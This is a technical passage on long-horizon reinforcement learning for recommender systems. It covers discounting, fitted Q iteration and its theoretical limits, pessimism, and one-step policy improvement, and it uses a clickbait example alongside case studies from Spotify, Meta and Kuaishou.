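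This does not support using a small γ, because the random play counts every reward up to the end of the game without discounting. In one of their illustrations, all the rewards arrive at the end. The algorithm still needs little search, whereas a small γ would reduce those rewards to almost nothing. In the clickbait example, if the site chooses at random after the first article and γ = 0.9, starting with clickbait is worth 2.8 and starting with a sound article is worth 3.4. Optimising only the first choice is also enough here to find the better article, as long as the score includes later rewards.

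Recommending content to people differs from playing these games in important ways. The games are deterministic, so the same actions always have the same result, and Laidlaw and colleagues leave environments with random outcomes to future work. Episodes also last at most 200 steps. A program can replay a game thousands of times from the same position, but a platform cannot return a reader to an earlier moment to try another headline. Random recommendations might also drive the reader away before the platform has learned much.

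### Keeping the horizon short and correcting the reward

If one step of choice can be enough, a team might train over a short horizon and add an estimate of everything that comes after it. Mazoure and colleagues do this with a method called Short Horizon Policy Improvement. Training covers *k* steps, about the length of a session, and ends with a bonus:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k\,\hat V(s_{t+k})$$

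The bonus, $\hat V$, is the expected later return from the state in which the session ends. The team estimates it beforehand from logs of the existing policy. In the simplest case, it could reflect how often a user in that state starts new sessions. Session-by-session training ignores this factor in monthly usage. Setting the bonus to zero reduces the method to ordinary session-based reinforcement learning, and also setting *k* = 1 reduces it to a contextual bandit.

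The bonus can correct even a one-step learner. If the clickbait site estimates the bonus from its own logs, the learner compares the same values as in the single-swap test, 3.12 for a sound article and 2.8 for clickbait, and chooses the sound article.

If the bonus were the exact return under the best policy, a myopic learner would be optimal. In practice, the bonus is an estimate of the return under the existing policy, which may be much lower. Mazoure and colleagues bound the loss when the bonus is within ε of the optimal value. With γ = 0.9 and a very long task, the resulting policy loses at most 100ε when *k* = 1 and about 3.6ε when *k* = 10. A longer session makes the result less sensitive to a bad bonus, but needs more data.

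The method also assumes that users' preferences stay the same, and that the logs contain enough of the states and actions the new policy would reach. Session-length training without a bonus is safe if recommendations do not affect whether people start another session, which a team would have to check.

The evidence comes from simulations. In an artificial recommendation task, policies trained on medium-length estimates scored 8,411, compared with 8,097 for one-step estimates. Full-length estimates averaged only 1,499 and varied widely between runs. Mazoure and colleagues also built a simulator from three weeks of data on 10,000 users of a real service, with renewed subscriptions as the goal. Their method scored −0.29, the existing policy −0.69 and a contextual bandit −1.53. The uncertainties on the first two scores were 0.21 and 0.3, so the improvement over the existing policy could be due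 to chance. They left testing on a live system and studying changing preferences to later work.

Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, change the reward at every step instead of adding a bonus at the end. They aim to maximise the total undiscounted reward over a known number of steps while training with a smaller γ. In their example, going left gives a reward of 0.5 at each of two steps, and going right gives 0 and then 2. Going right has the higher total, but its discounted total is higher only if 2γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, or γ > 1/3.

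One correction is to divide the reward at step *t* by γᵗ, which cancels the discount. At γ = 0.2, the delayed 2 becomes 10, which is worth 2 after discounting, so the learner goes right. Tessler and Mannor use this construction to prove that a suitable reward exists for any γ above zero. They also show that at γ = 0 no reward can preserve the ranking of every possible sequence. The corrected reward has to depend on time, and it can become very large. With γ = 0.9, a reward 99 steps away has to be multiplied by about 34,000, which multiplies any noise in it by the same factor.

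Their practical method learns the corrected reward from experience. It compares pairs of past sequences and adjusts the reward until the sequence with the higher actual total also has the higher discounted score. A standard algorithm trains the policy on this corrected reward. They tested the method on a simulated hopping robot over 1,000 steps. The ordinary algorithm did best at γ = 0.99 and became unstable above that. At 0.99, the corrected reward raised the average score over five runs from about 3,200 to 3,400, or 6%. It also helped at lower values of γ, though the results varied more from run to run, and it did not fix the instability.

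None of this involved users, and the method's requirements would be hard to meet in a recommender. People do not leave after a known number of visits, and the team would have to wait for long histories before ranking them. Keen readers will also have higher totals than casual ones whatever the site shows them. Unless the team compares similar people, the corrected reward may favour the articles keen readers happen to see, even if those articles did nothing to bring them back.

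## Training with fitted Q iteration

Once a team has chosen a reward and a discount factor, it has to learn the Q-function, usually from the current system's logs, because trying half-trained policies on real users could drive them away. *Fitted Q iteration* (FQI), which Damien Ernst, Pierre Geurts and Louis Wehenkel published in 2005, does this with ordinary regression. A team that already has a click model can keep the same software and change only the number the model learns to predict.

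### The algorithm

Each record in the log holds a state, the action the system took, the reward and the next state. FQI goes through these records repeatedly:

1. Begin with a Q-function that is zero everywhere.
2. For every record, calculate a target: the reward plus γ times the highest value that the current Q-function gives to any action in the next state.
3. Fit a regression model that predicts the target from the state and action. This model is the new Q-function.
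4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of passes. The finished policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

In symbols, pass *k* calculates a target $y_i$ for each of the *n* records and then finds the best fit within *F*, the set of functions that the regression model can represent:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s'_i,a') \qquad\qquad Q_k = \arg\min_{f \in F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(s_i,a_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

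On the first pass the target is the reward alone, so FQI starts by fitting a click model. Each further pass extends the prediction by one visit, so after *K* passes the Q-function estimates the best discounted total reward over *K* visits. Stopping after a few passes therefore limits the horizon to a few visits, however high γ is.

If a person never came back after a visit, the target for that visit is the reward alone. These final visits show which articles drive people away, so a program that discards them will miss the most serious harm. But someone who visited the day before the log ends may still return, so the team can train on visits up to a few weeks before the end and use the remaining weeks only to see who came back.

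### The clickbait example, pass by pass

In the two-state example from earlier, clickbait earns 1.0 from a trusting reader and disillusions her, a sound article earns 0.6 and keeps her trust, and a disillusioned reader gives 0.2 for anything. With γ = 0.9 and a log that contains every combination of reader and article, FQI produces these values:

| Pass | Clickbait, trusting reader | Sound article, trusting reader | Any article, disillusioned reader |
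|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.95 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 4.06 | 1.30 |
| 50 | 2.79 | 5.97 | 1.99 |
| Limit | 2.80 | 6.00 | 2.00 |

The first pass scores clickbait higher, as any click model would. On the second pass, clickbait is worth 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 1.18, because it leaves the reader disillusioned. The sound article is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 1.50, because it leaves the reader trusting, and the best first-pass score for a trusting reader is 1.00. That score comes from clickbait, so the plan at this point is to show a sound article today and clickbait tomorrow. From the third pass on, the plan starts with at least two sound articles.

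The policy is correct after two passes, but the values take dozens more to converge. A team that needs only the ranking of articles can stop much sooner than one that wants to forecast how many clicks a reader will make.

### When the log does not record trust

Now suppose that the log doesn't record trust, so all readers look the same to the program. The site chose articles at random, and half of the logged visits came from trusting readers. As in the merged model of the previous section, clickbait earns 0.6 on average and a sound article 0.4.

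On the second pass, FQI adds 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to both articles' values, which gives 1.14 and 0.94. The values converge to 6.0 and 5.8. Clickbait stays ahead by 0.2 on every pass and at every γ, because both articles lead to the same recorded next state and therefore the same predicted future reward. A multi-step objective doesn't help if the state doesn't record the long-run effect. A different share of trusting readers would change the size of the gap but not which article is ahead.

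*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) explains why this happens. When a program treats several states as one, FQI gives exactly the same answer as planning in a model that averages over those states. The forecasts are also far too high. Always showing clickbait to these readers would be worth 2.4 on average, not the forecast 6.0.

The log still contains evidence of the harm, but FQI discards it by replacing people's actual later rewards with predictions. If the site followed these readers for long enough and added up their discounted rewards, the average total would be 2.4 after clickbait and 2.7 after a sound article. A team can make this comparison on any log with random actions. If it ranks the actions differently from the Q-function, the state may be missing relevant information. The rankings can also differ when the state is complete,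 because the totals reflect random articles on later visits, while the Q-function's values are based on showing the best ones.

Random logging is important for this check. If the old system had shown sound articles mainly to trusting readers, those articles would look good partly because of who received them.

The remedy is to add information about the past to the state. In this example, one clickbait article disillusions a reader, so whether she has ever been shown clickbait determines her trust exactly. With that recorded in the state, FQI again finds the right policy. Real readers' trust is harder to infer, but counts of what a person has seen and the time since the last visit may capture some of it.

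### An experiment on bank advertisements

Theocharous and colleagues included both kinds of information when they compared FQI with a greedy method on logs from two banks' websites. One log covered a month of a campaign with 7 offers and about 200,000 interactions, of which about 20,000 came from visitors who saw random offers. The other had 12 offers and 4 million interactions, of which 250,000 came from such visitors. Each visitor saw either random offers or offers chosen by the bank's own targeting system for the whole campaign. The researchers trained policies on the data from targeted visitors and kept the rest for selecting and testing policies.

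Both methods trained one random forest per offer, averaging the predictions of many decision trees. The greedy forests predicted the immediate click. FQI started from those forests and retrained them on targets with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Both final policies showed the top-scoring offer 90% of the time and one of the other offers otherwise.

On both logs, the greedy policy had the higher estimated click-through rate and FQI had the higher estimated lifetime value, as expected if each method does best on the quantity it optimises. The result shows that the two metrics can rank policies differently on real data.

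This result is weak evidence that FQI would have earned the banks more clicks per customer. Theocharous and colleagues estimated both policies' scores from the logs, using confidence bounds explained in a later section, without testing either policy on visitors. Only about 5% of visits were repeat visits, or about 1.05 visits per visitor. Even a policy that doubled the number of repeat visits would raise lifetime value by only about 5% at the same click rate.

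The shortage of repeat visits also made FQI harder to train. The researchers kept only 20% of the facts about visitors for the greedy model, and had to discard even more for FQI. They calculated FQI's targets from pairs of adjacent visits, which suggests that training left out visits after which people didn't return. If so, FQI couldn't have learned which offers discouraged people from returning.

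### What the theory guarantees

In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) proved a limit on how far FQI's policy can fall short of the best possible one. They state it for costs, but it has the same form for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. With enough data, and with high probability, the policy after *K* passes satisfies

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\left(\sqrt{\beta}\,(2d + \varepsilon) + 2\gamma^{K/2}R_{\max}\right)$$

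The number β measures how poorly the log matches the situations that other policies would create. The number *d* is the largest error that the regression model would make on FQI's targets even with unlimited data, and ε is the error from having limited data. Halving ε requires roughly four times as many records. The last term is the error from stopping FQI after a limited number of passes.

The factor in front of the brackets grows very quickly with the horizon:

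| γ | Effective horizon | 2γ/(1 − γ)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,800 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,980,000 |

The limit grows with the horizon because an error in one pass enters the targets of the next, and the final policy acts on the accumulated error at every visit. At γ = 0.9, with rewards no larger than 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so the limit is informative only below 10. Even with β = 1 and *d* = 0, that requires ε to be less than about 0.006. The last term takes about 200 passes to fall below 0.1, though FQI found the right policy in the clickbait example after two. The guarantee is therefore too loose to predict how well a particular system will perform. It is more useful as a list of what can go wrong and a warning that every error matters more at a long horizon.

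Chen and Jiang give a simpler version for a model that can represent only a finite number of functions. If the loss is a fixed share of the largest possible return, the number of records needed is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies that number by 625.

In this version too, halving the loss takes four times the data. In *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026) obtain the same rate when the system chooses from a finite list, as most recommenders do. If the action is a continuous quantity, such as how many hours to wait before the next notification, halving the loss can take eight times the data. They prove that no method can improve on that rate in general. They also cite a 2024 result by Duan and Wainwright that, for linear models, twice the data is enough to halve the loss if the system meets certain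 stability conditions.

### Coverage

The log has good *coverage* if it contains plenty of the situations that a new policy would create. Chen and Jiang measure this with a number *C*. For each combination of state and action, they divide how often a policy could produce it at some step by how often it appears in the log. *C* is the largest of these ratios over all policies.

Suppose the clickbait site chooses articles at random and logs ten visits from each reader. Most readers are soon disillusioned, so only about 10% of the records show a trusting reader receiving a sound article. A policy that always shows sound articles would produce only such records, so *C* is about 10. This is manageable because FQI can combine records from different readers who were in the same state. If it required complete histories that matched the new policy, it could use only the one reader in 1,024 who received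 ten sound articles in a row.

If the old system always showed clickbait, the log has no record of a trusting reader being shown a sound article, and *C* is infinite. More data of the same kind would not help, so a myopic system that never varies its choices produces no data that could be used to correct it. The easiest protection is to show a small share of random recommendations well before anyone plans to train a replacement.

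Random recommendations don't always keep *C* small. Chen and Jiang proved that some systems would require an impossibly large log even if the team could choose how to collect it. In their example, every sequence of actions leads to a different final state, and one gives a slightly higher reward than the rest. With 20 articles and 10 visits, there would be about 10 trillion sequences to try. A much smaller log can be enough if a few conditions, such as trust and fatigue, drive people's behaviour and the recorded state reveals them.

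### Realizability and completeness

The other requirements concern the regression model. *Realizability* means that the model can represent the optimal Q-function. In ordinary prediction problems, a condition like this is usually sufficient, given enough data. FQI also needs *completeness*, which means that whenever the targets are computed from a Q-function the model can represent, the model can also represent the correct answer to that regression.

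A small example shows what can happen without completeness. Suppose users are either new or regular, every visit leads to the regular state, and nobody ever clicks, so the true values are all zero. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and predicts a value of θ for new users and 2θ for regular ones. It can represent the true values with θ = 0.

Suppose θ starts at 1 and γ = 0.9. The target for both kinds of user is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The model can't predict 1.8 for both, and if the log contains equal numbers of each, the best compromise is θ = 1.08. The next pass gives 1.17, and after 100 passes θ is about 2,200. At any γ below 5/6, θ would shrink towards zero, so the same model could train successfully at a short horizon and fail at a longer one.

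Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, trace this kind of failure to a 1996 result by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. The failure can happen even with unlimited data, perfect regression and a model that can represent the right answer.

A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the example, a model that could predict only zero would be complete, because its targets would be zero too. If it could also predict 1 for new users and 2 for regular ones, it would no longer be complete, because those predictions would lead to targets of 1.8 for both, which it can't predict. Chen and Jiang point out that enlarging a model can harm completeness but never realizability.

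In general, no algorithm can do without completeness. Chen and Jiang suspected this, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In the systems they constructed, *C* is at most 16 and the learner only has to choose between two Q-functions, yet the number of records needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. A recommender that remembers the last 20 items from a catalogue of 1,000 has 10⁶⁰ possible states, whose cube root is 10²⁰.

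These systems are designed to be difficult, and their logs include states that no policy could reach. The result is slightly weaker when the log has to come from real policies. The amount of data must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially with *C* or the effective horizon. Nobody has shown that recommenders are this difficult, but the result means that a large, varied log and a model that can represent the right answer don't guarantee success.

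Skipping the repeated passes and searching directly for a Q-function that agrees with its own targets can favour a wrong one, because each record shows only one of the possible next states. Suppose there is no immediate reward and a visit is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or one worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the correct prediction is 4.5, but the target is always either 0 or 9, so the correct Q-function has a squared error of 20.25. A wrong Q-function that gives both next states the same value could have no error.

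A second, independent next state for the same visit would reveal the difference, but only a simulator can supply one. Duan, Jin and Li (2021) proved in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that, without completeness and with only one next state per record, no algorithm can reliably find the Q-function that agrees best with its own targets unless the amount of data grows with the number of states.

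### Oscillation and overestimated values

Even if values don't explode, they can rise and fall from pass to pass without settling. Chen and Jiang proved that this will happen if no Q-function that the model can represent is the best fit to its own targets. The forests in the bank experiment oscillated in this way, so Theocharous and colleagues scored the policy after every pass on one group of visitors and kept the best. They then tested it on a separate group, which is essential because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.

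FQI overestimates values because step 2 takes the highest prediction. Suppose that ten articles all have a true value of 2.0, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 2.77. If similar errors occur on every pass, then at γ = 0.9 the overestimate builds up to about 6.9. This would do no harm if it were the same for every article, but *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) points out that the highest value often belongs to an action with only a few records, which happened to have good outcomes. FQI then builds its plan around reaching that action.

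Errors can accumulate even when coverage is good. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compares one-step targets, which contain one actual reward followed by a prediction, with targets that contain several actual rewards before the prediction. In its experiments, the Q-function had larger errors with one-step targets, and adjusting the training settings didn't solve the problem.

Using two actual rewards would also lead the site that didn't record trust to prefer the sound article, because the average two-visit total in its random log is 0.85 after a sound article and 0.78 after clickbait. However, the second reward depends on what the old system showed, which may differ from what the new one would show. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on fixed-length segments can also make the best policy indistinguishable from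 a worse one, even with unlimited data.

### Pessimism

A *pessimistic* method avoids actions that look good only because the log contains little information about them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of each estimate. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) applies this to repeated regression. After each pass, the program replaces the fitted value with

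$$Q_k^-(s,a) = \hat{Q}_k(s,a) - b_k(s,a)$$

where $b_k$ is a margin wide enough to cover the likely error. It uses these lower values both to calculate the next targets and to choose actions.

Suppose a sound article appears in 10,000 records and has an estimated value of 5.9, give or take 0.2, while a quiz appears in 12 records and has an estimated value of 7.0, give or take 3.0. Ordinary FQI picks the quiz because its estimate is higher. The pessimistic version subtracts the uncertainty from each estimate, compares 5.7 with 4.0, and picks the article. If the quiz is really worth 6.5, the site loses some value by showing the article, but it avoids risking its readers' goodwill on an estimate from 12 records.

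The guarantee for ordinary FQI requires a log that covers every policy it might consider. Jiang and Xie show that the pessimistic version can compete with any single policy that the log covers well, and that its loss relative to that policy is at most twice the sum of the discounted margins along the way. In the one-step example, whichever item the program chose would be at most 0.4 worse than the sound article, as long as the margins are correct.

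Liu and colleagues use a simpler form of pessimism. Their version of FQI estimates how often each combination of state and action appears in the log, and treats any combination below a threshold as worth zero. It also never chooses such a combination if a better-covered one has a positive value. The filter has to consider the state as well as the action, because an action that the old system always chose in a certain state may look well covered even if that state appears only twice in the log.

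They tested this on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, using 10,000 records from policies with different amounts of randomness. Averaged over ten runs, the filtered version did better than ordinary FQI and copying the old policy at every level of randomness. But they reported each method with the threshold that worked best, which a team without a simulator would have to guess. They suggest checking how often the finished policy's choices pass the filter, and lowering the threshold if few do. Their guarantee for this version also contains an extra error term that isn't always small.

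Pessimism relaxes the need for coverage but not the requirements on the regression model. Jiang and Xie note that the version with margins usually needs a stronger form of completeness, because subtracting the margin can produce a function outside the model's range. Reliable margins are available for linear models but hard to obtain for neural networks, and the common shortcuts lose the guarantee. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) observes that earlier work had weakened either the coverage or the completeness requirement, but not both.

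Pessimism also doesn't help when the state leaves out trust. The random log in that example has many records of both articles, so the margins would be narrow and the policy would still choose clickbait.

The pessimistic method can even preserve a myopic policy. If the old system showed trusting readers almost nothing but clickbait, the sound article has a wide margin or falls below the threshold, so the method chooses clickbait again. The guarantee still holds because showing clickbait is the best policy that the log covers.

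## Improving an existing policy with estimates of long-run value

Fitted Q iteration looks for the best possible policy, so its targets assume that the system will make the best choice at every later visit, even if the log contains few examples of those choices. A team can instead aim for the easier goal of beating its current policy. It then needs to estimate the long-run reward of each recommendation if the current policy makes all the later ones. The log contains direct evidence of this because the current policy made the recommendations recorded there.

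### The policy improvement step

Call the current policy π₀. The team first estimates its Q-function, $Q^{\pi_0}(s,a)$, which is the expected return from showing item *a* once in state *s* and then leaving the current system in charge. The new policy is greedy on that Q-function:

$$\pi^+(s) = \arg\max_a Q^{\pi_0}(s,a)$$

The simplest estimate is the average discounted reward that people gave after seeing the item. Another common method, SARSA, works like FQI but builds its targets from the next action the system took rather than the highest-scoring one, so the targets do not accumulate the overestimates described in the previous section. Both methods still need some random recommendations to cover items that the current system would not choose.

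If the current policy always shows clickbait, this comparison is the single-swap test from earlier. With a trusting reader and γ = 0.9, the sound article scores 3.12 and clickbait 2.8, so the new policy shows the sound article. Because it does so at every visit, its actual return is 6.0, the highest available.

If the estimates are exact, the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state. Suppose the site uses the new rule for one visit and then returns to the old policy. It does at least as well as if it had kept the old policy throughout, because the rule picks the item with the highest value under that plan. Using the rule for a second visit doesn't make the result worse, since the same reasoning applies to whatever state the reader is in by then. Repeating the argument for each later visit extends it to a site that always uses the new rule.

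The size of the gain follows from an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, which Maystre and colleagues adapt to recommenders:

$$V^{\pi^+}(s) - V^{\pi_0}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left(Q^{\pi_0}(s_t,\pi^+(s_t)) - V^{\pi_0}(s_t)\right)\right]$$

The inner bracket is the gain from making one new choice and then going back to the old policy. The total gain is the discounted sum of these gains over the states the new policy visits. In the example, each visit contributes 3.12 − 2.8 = 0.32, so the total gain is 0.32/(1 − 0.9) = 3.2, the difference between 2.8 and 6.0.

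### What estimation errors can cost

Real estimates contain errors. If each one is within ε of the true value, the new policy may pick an item that is up to 2ε worse than the old choice, because it can overestimate the new item by ε and underestimate the old one by ε. The mistake can recur at every visit, so by the identity above the new policy can lose up to

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.9, errors of 0.1 in the value estimates could reduce long-run value by as much as 2. They would do no harm in the clickbait example, because the two values are 0.32 apart and two errors of 0.1 can close the gap by only 0.2. The danger comes from repeated choices between articles of nearly equal value. Suppose two articles always lead to the same next state, and one earns 0.02 less per visit. Errors of slightly more than 0.01 can reverse their order, and the site then loses 0.02 at every visit,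 or 0.2 in total.

A cautious team could replace the old choice only when another item's estimate is more than 2ε higher. The return then cannot fall, though the site gives up some small gains. Nobody knows ε exactly, so the team would have to use a statistical margin instead.

The identity sums over the states that the new policy visits, so the estimates need to be accurate in those states, which may be rare in the log. Most readers in the clickbait site's log are already disillusioned, and the choice of article makes no difference to them. A model could predict their behaviour almost perfectly, and so have a low average error, while misjudging the few trusting readers on whom the new policy depends.

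### Spotify's podcast recommendations

The podcast system at Spotify applies one improvement step to one part of the app. The existing policy filled a banner on the home screen with the show that a listener was most likely to play. Maystre and colleagues kept its prediction model and multiplied the result by a second estimate:

$$\text{score} = \text{chance of listening} \times (1 + \text{predicted later listening days})$$

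The 1 stands for the day of the first listen. The second term, called *stickiness*, is the number of days in the following two months on which the person will play the show again. Suppose a comedy show has a 10% chance of a first listen and two later listening days, while a history show has a 6% chance and nine later days. The old policy picks the comedy. The new one scores the comedy 0.10 × (1 + 2) = 0.30 and the history show 0.06 × (1 + 9) = 0.60, so it picks the history show.

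To predict stickiness, the researchers took everyone who had discovered a show anywhere in the app at least 60 days earlier and counted the days on which each person came back to it. For each show, they then fitted a linear regression to predict that count from a numerical summary of a listener's tastes. The estimates for shows with few listeners were closer to a typical value.

This score is a simplified form of a more general one. Let $p_1$ be the chance that someone plays a show today if the banner recommends it, and $p_0$ the chance if it doesn't. Let $V_1$ and $V_0$ be the expected later listening days after a day with and without a listen. The value of the recommendation is then

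$$(p_1 - p_0) \times \left[(1 + V_1) - V_0\right]$$

For a show that is new to the listener, $p_0$ and $V_0$ are close to zero, because few people find any particular show by themselves. The researchers confirmed this by having the system choose shows for some listeners without displaying them. These listeners were about a tenth as likely to discover the chosen show as listeners who were shown it.

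The full formula matters for familiar shows. Someone who plays a news podcast every morning might have a 90% chance of listening with the banner and 88% without it, so the banner adds only 2 percentage points. For someone who has drifted away from the show, the banner might raise the chance from 5% to 20%. The researchers found a similar pattern in their analysis of three podcasts, where the effects were often largest among people who had listened less. They used past data for this analysis and have not tested recommendations of familiar shows in a live experiment.

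The formula assumes that recommending one show does not change how much people listen to others. It also assumes that a recommendation affects a person's later listening only through whether she plays the show, which is a surrogacy assumption like the one behind the surrogate index. The summary of her tastes and her history with the show must contain everything else that is relevant. Finally, the model assumes that people leave Spotify at a fixed rate, whatever it recommends, so it cannot account for the harm in the clickbait example, where a bad recommendation drives someone away. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that a poor recommendation may annoy people into closing the app, but leave this out to keep the system simple.

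The first live test ran for a week in twelve markets, with between 3 and 74 eligible shows in each. Every user received one recommendation, and the researchers followed the results for 60 days. They assigned users at random to four groups:

- the existing policy;
- the new score, with stickiness predicted for each listener;
- the new score, with each show's average stickiness;
- the chance of listening multiplied by the square root of average stickiness, which gives stickiness less weight.

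All four policies picked the same show for about 37% of users. Among the rest, the personalised score led to fewer first listens than the existing policy, but over the 60 days people spent 81% more minutes on the recommended show and played it on 32% more days. Median listening time also rose by more than 80%, so a few devoted fans do not explain the result. The stickiness predictions were almost exactly right on average, which supports the assumption that people are as likely to keep listening to a show they found through the banner as to one they found through search.

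The 81% refers only to listening to the recommended show, some of which may have replaced other listening. A second test partly addressed this problem. For nine weeks, the researchers used the new score to rank a row of podcasts near the top of the home screen, drawn from tens of thousands of eligible shows. In the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than under the existing policy. The number of people who had found at least one lasting new show, meaning one they played on three or more days for at least two hours in total, rose by 5.4%. The effect on total listening took many weeks to appear in full, so a short test would have understated it. The total covers only podcasts, so people may still have listened to less music.

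### The 120,000-fold saving in data

Recommending shows at random and comparing people's total listening over the next 60 days could avoid all these assumptions, but the results would be noisy because a single recommendation is a tiny part of two months of listening. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health.

They used data from the banner test to show how much difference this makes. They treated the choice between the old and new policies as a single action and estimated its value in three ways. The first was the average time people spent on all podcasts over 60 days, and the second was the average time they spent on the recommended show. The third, which matches Spotify's method, multiplied the share of people who played the show by the average later listening of people who had discovered a show.

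The first method could not distinguish the two policies even with 2.56 million recommendations. Its standard error was more than 350 times that of the third method. The data required grow with the square of the standard error, so the first method would need over 120,000 times as much data as the third to detect a difference of the same size.

Much of this saving comes from the assumptions. The three methods have the same expected result only if a recommendation affects nothing except listening to the recommended show. If it also persuades some people to stop using the app, the first method would detect the loss with enough data, but the other two would miss it however much data the team collected. Spotify's method makes it practical to optimise for one kind of long-run benefit, but the team has to check for the others with ordinary long experiments.

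### Meta's advertising auctions

Many advertising systems choose between ads by auction. Each ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as buying something or subscribing, which the industry calls a *conversion*. The score is myopic because it counts only immediate conversions. It also determines the company's revenue, so Meta was unwilling to replace it entirely. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, blended it with a Q-function for long-run conversions:

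$$\text{new score} = (1-\alpha)\, f(s,a) + \alpha\, Q^{\pi_0}(s,a)$$

Here *f* is the auction score and α is a number from 0 to 1. With exact Q-values, this policy also brings at least as many long-run conversions as the old one from every state. If the blended score selects a different ad from the auction's usual choice, that ad must have a lower *f*, so it can win only if its Q-value is higher. Every change therefore improves long-run conversions, and the identity above adds up these improvements.

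The company used SARSA to estimate the Q-function. It discounted by the number of days between visits, at about 0.8 per day, and treated anyone who stayed away for 15 days as gone, so a departure lowers the estimated value of the ads that person last saw. The researchers chose α = 0.96 so that the Q-function would contribute less than 8% of the total. The contribution can be this small despite the high α because the two scores are on different scales.

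In a six-week live test with about 40 million users in each group, the new policy produced between 4% and 10% more conversions from a similar number of ads. This is a large gain for such a small adjustment, but the test doesn't show how much of it came from giving weight to later conversions. The Q-function includes immediate conversions and ignores bids, so adding it favours ads that people respond to over ads with high bids, even if later conversions are given no weight. A third group with the same blend but γ = 0 would have separated the two effects. Xu and colleagues also don't report revenue, which could have fallen if the new policy chose ads with lower bids.

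### Return time as the reward at Kuaishou

Spotify rewards its program for later use of a show, and Meta for responses to ads. The video platform Kuaishou instead rewards its program when users come back soon. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes this program, which tries to minimise the discounted sum of the gaps between a user's sessions. It applies the discount factor γ only when a new session begins. If it discounted after every video, a return time recorded after dozens of videos would carry almost no weight in the choice of the first.

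The program chooses videos indirectly, by setting the weights that combine other models' predictions into a ranking. Those models predict eight kinds of response to each video, including watch time, likes and comments. One neural network estimates the Q-function, and another improves the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that the first network predicts will bring people back sooner.

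Return times are noisy, since people also stay away because of work or holidays. Cai and colleagues therefore divide each return time by its predicted length, and train separate policies for frequent and infrequent users. They also add rewards for watch time and interactions, because return times arrive too late and too rarely for efficient training. The finished system therefore optimises these signals as well as retention.

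They first compared several methods in a simulator built from public Kuaishou data:

| Method | Average days until return | Users returning the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Trial-and-error search for ranking weights | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method | 2.009 | 59.2% |
| Return time only, γ = 0 | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| Return time only, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full system | 1.892 | 61.8% |

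Raising γ from 0 to 0.9 brought people back about an hour sooner on average. The version with γ = 0 already minimises the wait until the next session, so it is not myopic in the usual sense. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of also counting later sessions. This benefit was smaller than that of the other techniques. The researchers give no margins of error.

In a live test against the search method, the full system increased how often people opened the app by 0.45% and the number of daily users by 0.2%. The gains built up slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply until about day 100. Cai and colleagues say a change of 0.1% in daily users is statistically significant on platforms of this kind. This is good evidence that the system brought people back more often, but the live test had no group with γ = 0, so it is not evidence that a longer horizon caused the increase.

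A team that copies this reward has to be careful with users who never return. Kuaishou caps each gap at three times its predicted length, so a departure that ended the record would add at most 3 to the total penalty. A loyal user with ordinary gaps adds about 1 per session, for a discounted total of about 20 at Kuaishou's γ of 0.95. A program minimising that total would therefore score better when users left. Adding a large final penalty for each departure would prevent this.

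### Policy gradients over a listening session

A *policy gradient* method starts from a policy that picks items with certain probabilities and makes items followed by high returns more likely. It has no separate step of choosing greedily. The classic version, REINFORCE, is designed for data produced by the policy being trained. Logged data comes from an older policy, so each example needs a weight to correct for the difference between the two policies.

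Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, study how far this correction should extend. For the track played at step *t*, their weight is

$$w_t = \min\left(c,\ \prod_{j=t}^{t+K-1} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_j \mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_j \mid s_j)}\right)$$

Earlier work used *K* = 1, which corrects only for the current track and so values each track as if the old policy would choose everything after it, as a single improvement step does. A song might have a high return in the log because the old policy always followed it with a popular album. If the new policy would rarely play that album, the song should get less credit. A larger *K* reduces the song's weight because the new policy is unlikely to make the same later choices.

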